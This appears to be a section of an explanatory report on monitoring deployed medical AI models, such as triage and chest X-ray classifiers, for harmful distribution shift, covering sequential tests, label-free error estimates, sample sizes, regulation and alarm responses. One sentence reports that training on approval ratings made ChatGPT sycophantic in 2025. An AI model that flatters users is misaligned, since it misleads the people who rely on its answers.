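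In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether an alarm always indicates harm. They altered the numbers that two public chest X-ray models compute from an image just before the final layer. They chose alterations that have no effect on the final layer's results, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A detector monitoring those internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one monitoring the five outputs relevant to the study raised none. The first detector was correct that something had changed, but the change could not affect any of the model's answers.

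When the researchers altered the X-rays with noise, blur, rotation and similar changes, the internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. Both models had AUCs on the new X-rays (0.733 and 0.714) below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept these models but limited their claims, then repeated the experiment with two better models. The internal detector again raised an alarm for all six harmless alterations, but it missed all six that deliberately shifted the model's outputs, including four that the output detector caught. A hospital therefore can't assume that the more easily triggered detector is safer.

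### Tracking errors without constant false alarms

Errors are the most direct evidence of harm, but a hospital that checks for them often will get false alarms. Suppose it runs 100 independent tests a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed, only 0.6% of days would have no false alarms. The hospital would average five a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

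Repeating a single test causes a similar problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate. The test kept to that rate when run once, but when it was recalculated as new data arrived, the chance of at least one false alarm quickly passed 10%. The hospital could make each test stricter to compensate, but the usual corrections ignore the overlap between today's data and yesterday's, so real problems take longer to find.

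Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone looks. They can be understood as a series of bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary pot of £1 and bets against the claim that its model's error rate is still 2%. The pot doubles after each error and shrinks to 0.96/0.98 of its value, or about 98%, after each correct answer. If the error rate really is 2%, these bets neither gain nor lose on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the pot ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the hospital raises an alarm at £20, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%. If the error rate has doubled to 4%, the pot will typically reach £20 after roughly 400 patients.

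Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a version that doesn't require the hospital to guess the new error rate:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, and decide how large an increase to tolerate.
2. Use labelled cases from before release to calculate an upper limit on the model's original risk.
3. As correct answers arrive, calculate a lower limit on the risk since release, using a formula that remains valid however often someone checks it.
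4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

The hospital can also replace the original risk with a fixed limit, such as τ. The test needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and it ignores harmless ones. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers applied several distortions and treated a 10% rise in errors as harmful. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that consistently caused such a rise, though it may look like the mildest one to a person.

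This guarantee has a weakness for a hospital with a monthly limit, because the test tracks the average risk since release when the risk can change over time. Suppose the model has a 2% error rate for a year and then jumps to 6%. With equal numbers of patients each month, the average stays at or below 4% for another 12 months, so an alarm during that time would count as false. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them finds a problem. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the hospital can control the average time before one occurs.

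*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) builds on the betting approach by adding a second test that monitors only the inputs. If the inputs change, the main test adjusts for the change and continues. In the paper's example, a sepsis model's patients become younger, which should make prediction easier. If the main test still raises an alarm after adjusting, the input change is probably too extreme to correct. If it raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, the likely cause is concept shift. The two tests together help identify the cause of an alarm, but a concept shift that coincides with an input change could be mistaken for an extreme input change.

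WATCH found concept shifts faster than the method from Podkopaev and Ramdas. On three public datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, its average delay was 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for the other method. The advantage was much smaller for versions designed to allow occasional false alarms, and on one dataset the delays were almost equal. The methods also differ in what they test for, as WATCH looks for any unexpected change in how the model's predictions relate to the correct answers, while the other method tests whether the risk has passed a limit. Prinster and colleagues later found and corrected a missing assumption in one of their theorems, and they say their experiments are unaffected.

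All these tests require correct answers to compare with the model's output, but the outcomes a hospital records can be misleading. A patient whom the model marks as routine may go home and die elsewhere without the hospital learning of it. A correct sepsis warning can look false if prompt treatment stops the patient from getting worse. The hospital therefore needs to follow up a random sample of patients, including those marked as routine, and have doctors judge each patient's condition at the time the model gave its score.

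### Estimating errors without correct answers

If correct answers won't arrive for months, the hospital can estimate the model's error rate from its confidence. Suppose that, in past tests, the model was right 98% of the time when it reported 98% confidence, and its confidence matched its accuracy at other levels too. Today it is 98% confident about 800 patients and 80% confident about 200. The hospital would expect 16 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, or 5.6% overall. If the usual estimate is 3%, something may have gone wrong.

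An accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence can detect an influx of hard-to-predict patients on the day they arrive. But it depends on the model's confidence still matching its accuracy, which is hard to verify without the correct answers. After a concept shift, the model will give the same patients the same scores with the same confidence, so the estimate won't change even if accuracy has fallen.

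Badea and colleagues found that the accuracy of such estimates also depends on the kind of harm being predicted. They used the change in a model's average predicted probability to predict how much its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) would worsen. The typical error was less than half that of a simple baseline, which assumed the average harm from other kinds of image change. But for loss of AUC, the error was 63% larger than the baseline's. A hospital that wants to predict missed emergencies would therefore have to validate the estimate for that specific harm.

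A few correct answers can make these estimates much safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to supply answers for many cases, then corrects that model's bias with a small set of true answers. Suppose the second model checks 10,000 triage scores and labels 3% of them wrong. Doctors check another 200 and find that 5% are wrong, while the second model labels only 4% of those 200 wrong. The second model misses about one percentage point of errors, so the corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%.

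The correction works on average no matter how poor the second model is, as long as the doctors' cases are a random sample of the same patients. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the hospital may detect a problem sooner than it would with the 200 cases alone. A poor one can add noise, but the hospital can then rely on it less. The resulting test limits false alarms in the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Like theirs, it tracks the average risk since release, so it has the same weakness after a long good period.

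### How many cases a rare harm requires

For a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the approximate number of labelled cases needed is

n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the known original error rate and p₁ is the new one. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the hospital needs about 390 cases. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 80,000. At 100 labelled cases a month, that is a difference between four months and 67 years. The larger figure is also slightly optimistic, because the formula is less accurate for rare events. An exact calculation puts the chance of detection with 80,000 cases nearer 73%.

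In both examples, the test needs about 16 errors where the hospital would once have expected 8. For a rare harm, the hospital waits longer but still needs roughly eight extra errors before the evidence is convincing. If each error is a death, that is far too many, and the hospital should investigate the first death without waiting for a statistical test.

Larger rises are easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 36 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly shows that the expected delay of its sequential method shrinks as the harm grows. A hospital can also look for more common warning signs, such as a nurse overruling the model just in time, or share data with other hospitals. Fifty hospitals of the same size could collect 80,000 cases in 16 months, but a fault at only one of them might then go unnoticed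 in the average.

### When nobody agrees on the correct answer

General-purpose language models are harder to monitor because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. For example, two doctors may want different things from a summary of the same notes. A hospital can still measure whether its chatbot's summaries meet specific requirements, such as including every allergy in the notes and giving doses that match the prescription. It can also measure how often the chatbot refuses a request, how often nurses rewrite its summaries, and how many complaints there are per 1,000 conversations.

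These measures help to spot a sudden change, but they need interpretation. A fall in refusals may mean the chatbot has become more helpful or less safe. Nurses may stop correcting summaries because the summaries have improved or because the ward is too busy. Approval ratings come only from people who choose to give them. In 2025, OpenAI's use of such ratings in training helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic.

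Another option is to send the same test cases to the live system every day. If a medical chatbot misses a penicillin allergy that it caught yesterday, a change in the patients can't be the cause, though chance might be. Repeating the case several times would help show whether it was chance. Daily tests can detect a silent update or a server fault, but they won't reveal new kinds of requests from real users.

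For qualities such as clarity or tact, the hospital can have people rate a random sample of conversations against written criteria. It should also report how often the raters disagree. If two doctors disagree on whether a summary is acceptable in 15% of cases, the hospital can't conclude much from a drop in the approval rate from 90% to 88% unless it knows that the same raters applied the same standard.

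A language model can rate far more conversations than doctors can, and this is one of the tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their method. The hospital could correct the model's ratings with a small sample of doctors' ratings, as in the triage example. This brings the model's ratings into line with the doctors' ratings, but it would not remove mistakes the doctors tend to share. If the hospital changes the rating model, it needs to rate old conversations again with the new one.

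### What the law requires

In Great Britain, new surveillance rules for medical devices took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must plan how they will collect and analyse data on a device throughout its use, and report serious incidents to the MHRA, in most cases within 15 days. They must also report significant rises in the number or severity of incidents. A triage model that counts as a medical device falls under these rules, so the White Paper's call for regular review now has some legal force in medicine. But the rules cover all medical devices, including those without software, and don't specify how to test whether a model's accuracy has declined. If a model misses an emergency, the incident may never be reported unless someone connects it with the model.

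Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 adds duties for organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals. They must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. This division makes sense because the hospital has the patients' results and the developer can repair the model.

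These duties will have little practical effect for some time. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses, but a triage system sold as a medical device might fall under the later date. EU law on medical devices already requires surveillance.

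American work on monitoring AI is mostly advisory. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, what should trigger further evaluation and how to respond. The request created no new duty, although manufacturers already have to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary risk management framework for AI recommends plans for monitoring systems after release, responding to incidents and taking systems out of use.

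None of these rules or frameworks sets a minimum number of labelled cases or a maximum rate of false alarms. A manufacturer could have a seemingly thorough surveillance plan but collect too few labelled cases to notice that its model's error rate had doubled.

### Responding to an alarm

An input alarm should usually lead to an investigation first. The hospital can check whether a supplier has updated the system, a machine has new software or a data link has broken. If the cause isn't obvious, doctors should label a fresh sample of cases. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detectors to decide when to pay for labels. Badea and colleagues argue that an alarm about a model's internal numbers may justify checking the equipment and data, whereas evidence of harm supports stronger action, such as human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

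If the problem affects only some patients, the hospital can restrict the model to the others. Nurses might assess everyone over 75 themselves while the model continues to score younger patients. In the mammography case, a clinic could have suspended the AI for scans from upgraded machines until it had set a new threshold. Restrictions are easy to reverse, so the hospital can impose one on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw the model.

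Returning to an earlier version works when an update caused the problem. If the errors began on the day the supplier released a new triage model, restoring the old one will probably fix them. That won't help if the patients have changed, because the old model will be used on the same patients. It would not have helped in the mammography case either, because the scanning equipment had changed.

Withdrawing a model is right when it does more harm than the hospital's best alternative. When Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, it also lost any correct ones, so staff had to recognise sepsis without them. A hospital needs to practise its fallback before an emergency. It also needs to decide who can switch the model off at night, since a committee that meets monthly can't respond to a sudden failure. Wong and colleagues think any health system that uses AI in care has a responsibility to be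 able to assess and disable alerts quickly.

The hospital should also decide in advance what evidence it needs to restore the model, such as a miss rate below τ on recent cases in every patient group. It then needs a new reference period for its input monitor, or the monitor will keep comparing current patients with a population the hospital no longer serves. The limit τ should stay the same, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed.
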